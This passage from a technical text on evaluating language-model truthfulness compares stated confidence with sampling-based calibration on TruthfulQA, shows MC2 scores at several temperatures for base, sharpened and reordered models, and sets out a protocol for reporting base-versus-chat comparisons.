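A chat model can also state its confidence in words or numbers. In 2023, Tian and colleagues compared this with sampling on TruthfulQA. GPT-4's ECE was 0.445 with sampling, 0.350 when it gave one answer with a probability, and 0.198 when it gave four possible answers with a probability for each. AUC, which measures whether more confident answers are more often right, rose from 0.46 with sampling to 0.62 with one stated probability, but did not rise further with four answers. Asking for alternatives seems to have made GPT-4 state lower probabilities without helping it tell right answers from wrong ones. Claude 1's ECE did not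 improve with one stated probability (0.440, compared with 0.432 for sampling).

Stated confidence can therefore help users decide when to trust a chat model, but it is a poor basis for comparing that model with its base version. A base model has not learned to follow a request for a probability, and may just continue the text with a plausible number. Leng and colleagues found that preference training can also inflate the confidence that chat models state. Another option, for reasoning models with public weights, is to train a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether its forecast is correct. Sarfati and colleagues found that such classifiers were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. However, they need their own labelled data, and training one for each model adds another difference to the comparison.

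### A protocol for reporting

When the weights are available, computing MC2 at several temperatures shows much more than a single score. The next table does this for the three two-answer questions used earlier. The base model gives the true answers shares of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. One chat model only multiplies the base model's log-odds by 2.5, while the other also ranks the true answer above the myth on the third question.

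| Temperature | Base model | Sharpened only | Sharpened and reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.631 | 0.665 | 0.949 |
| 1 | 0.567 | 0.631 | 0.787 |
| 2.5 | 0.528 | 0.567 | 0.633 |
| 6.25 | 0.511 | 0.528 | 0.555 |

The sharpened model's scores are the base model's scores moved down one row. No such shift turns the base model's scores into the reordered model's. As the temperature falls further, the base and sharpened models approach 0.667 and the reordered model approaches 1. Real fine-tuning affects scores by a different amount on each question, so the curves won't match this neatly, and averages can be similar because changes on different questions cancel out. Still, if a chat model's advantage disappears after such a shift, its higher MC2 score is weak evidence of greater truthfulness.

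A report comparing a base model with a chat model should include:

1. **MC1 and MC2 together**, from the same model versions, answer lists and software, with a statement of whether the calculation corrects for length.
2. **The total probability of the listed answers** for each model. If it falls sharply after fine-tuning, the list has become less representative of what the model writes.
3. **MC2 at a range of temperatures**, applied to the log-probabilities of complete answers, so that the order within each list stays the same.
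4. **Results in both prompt formats**, with the same worked examples. The chat model should take the test with and without its template, and the base model with a plain prompt and with the role markers written as ordinary text. Repeating the test with a few paraphrases of each question would show how much the result depends on wording.
5. **Judged replies from both models**, with the temperature, number of samples, judge and judging instructions. The report should give the truthful and informative shares separately, and state whether the chat model reasoned before answering.
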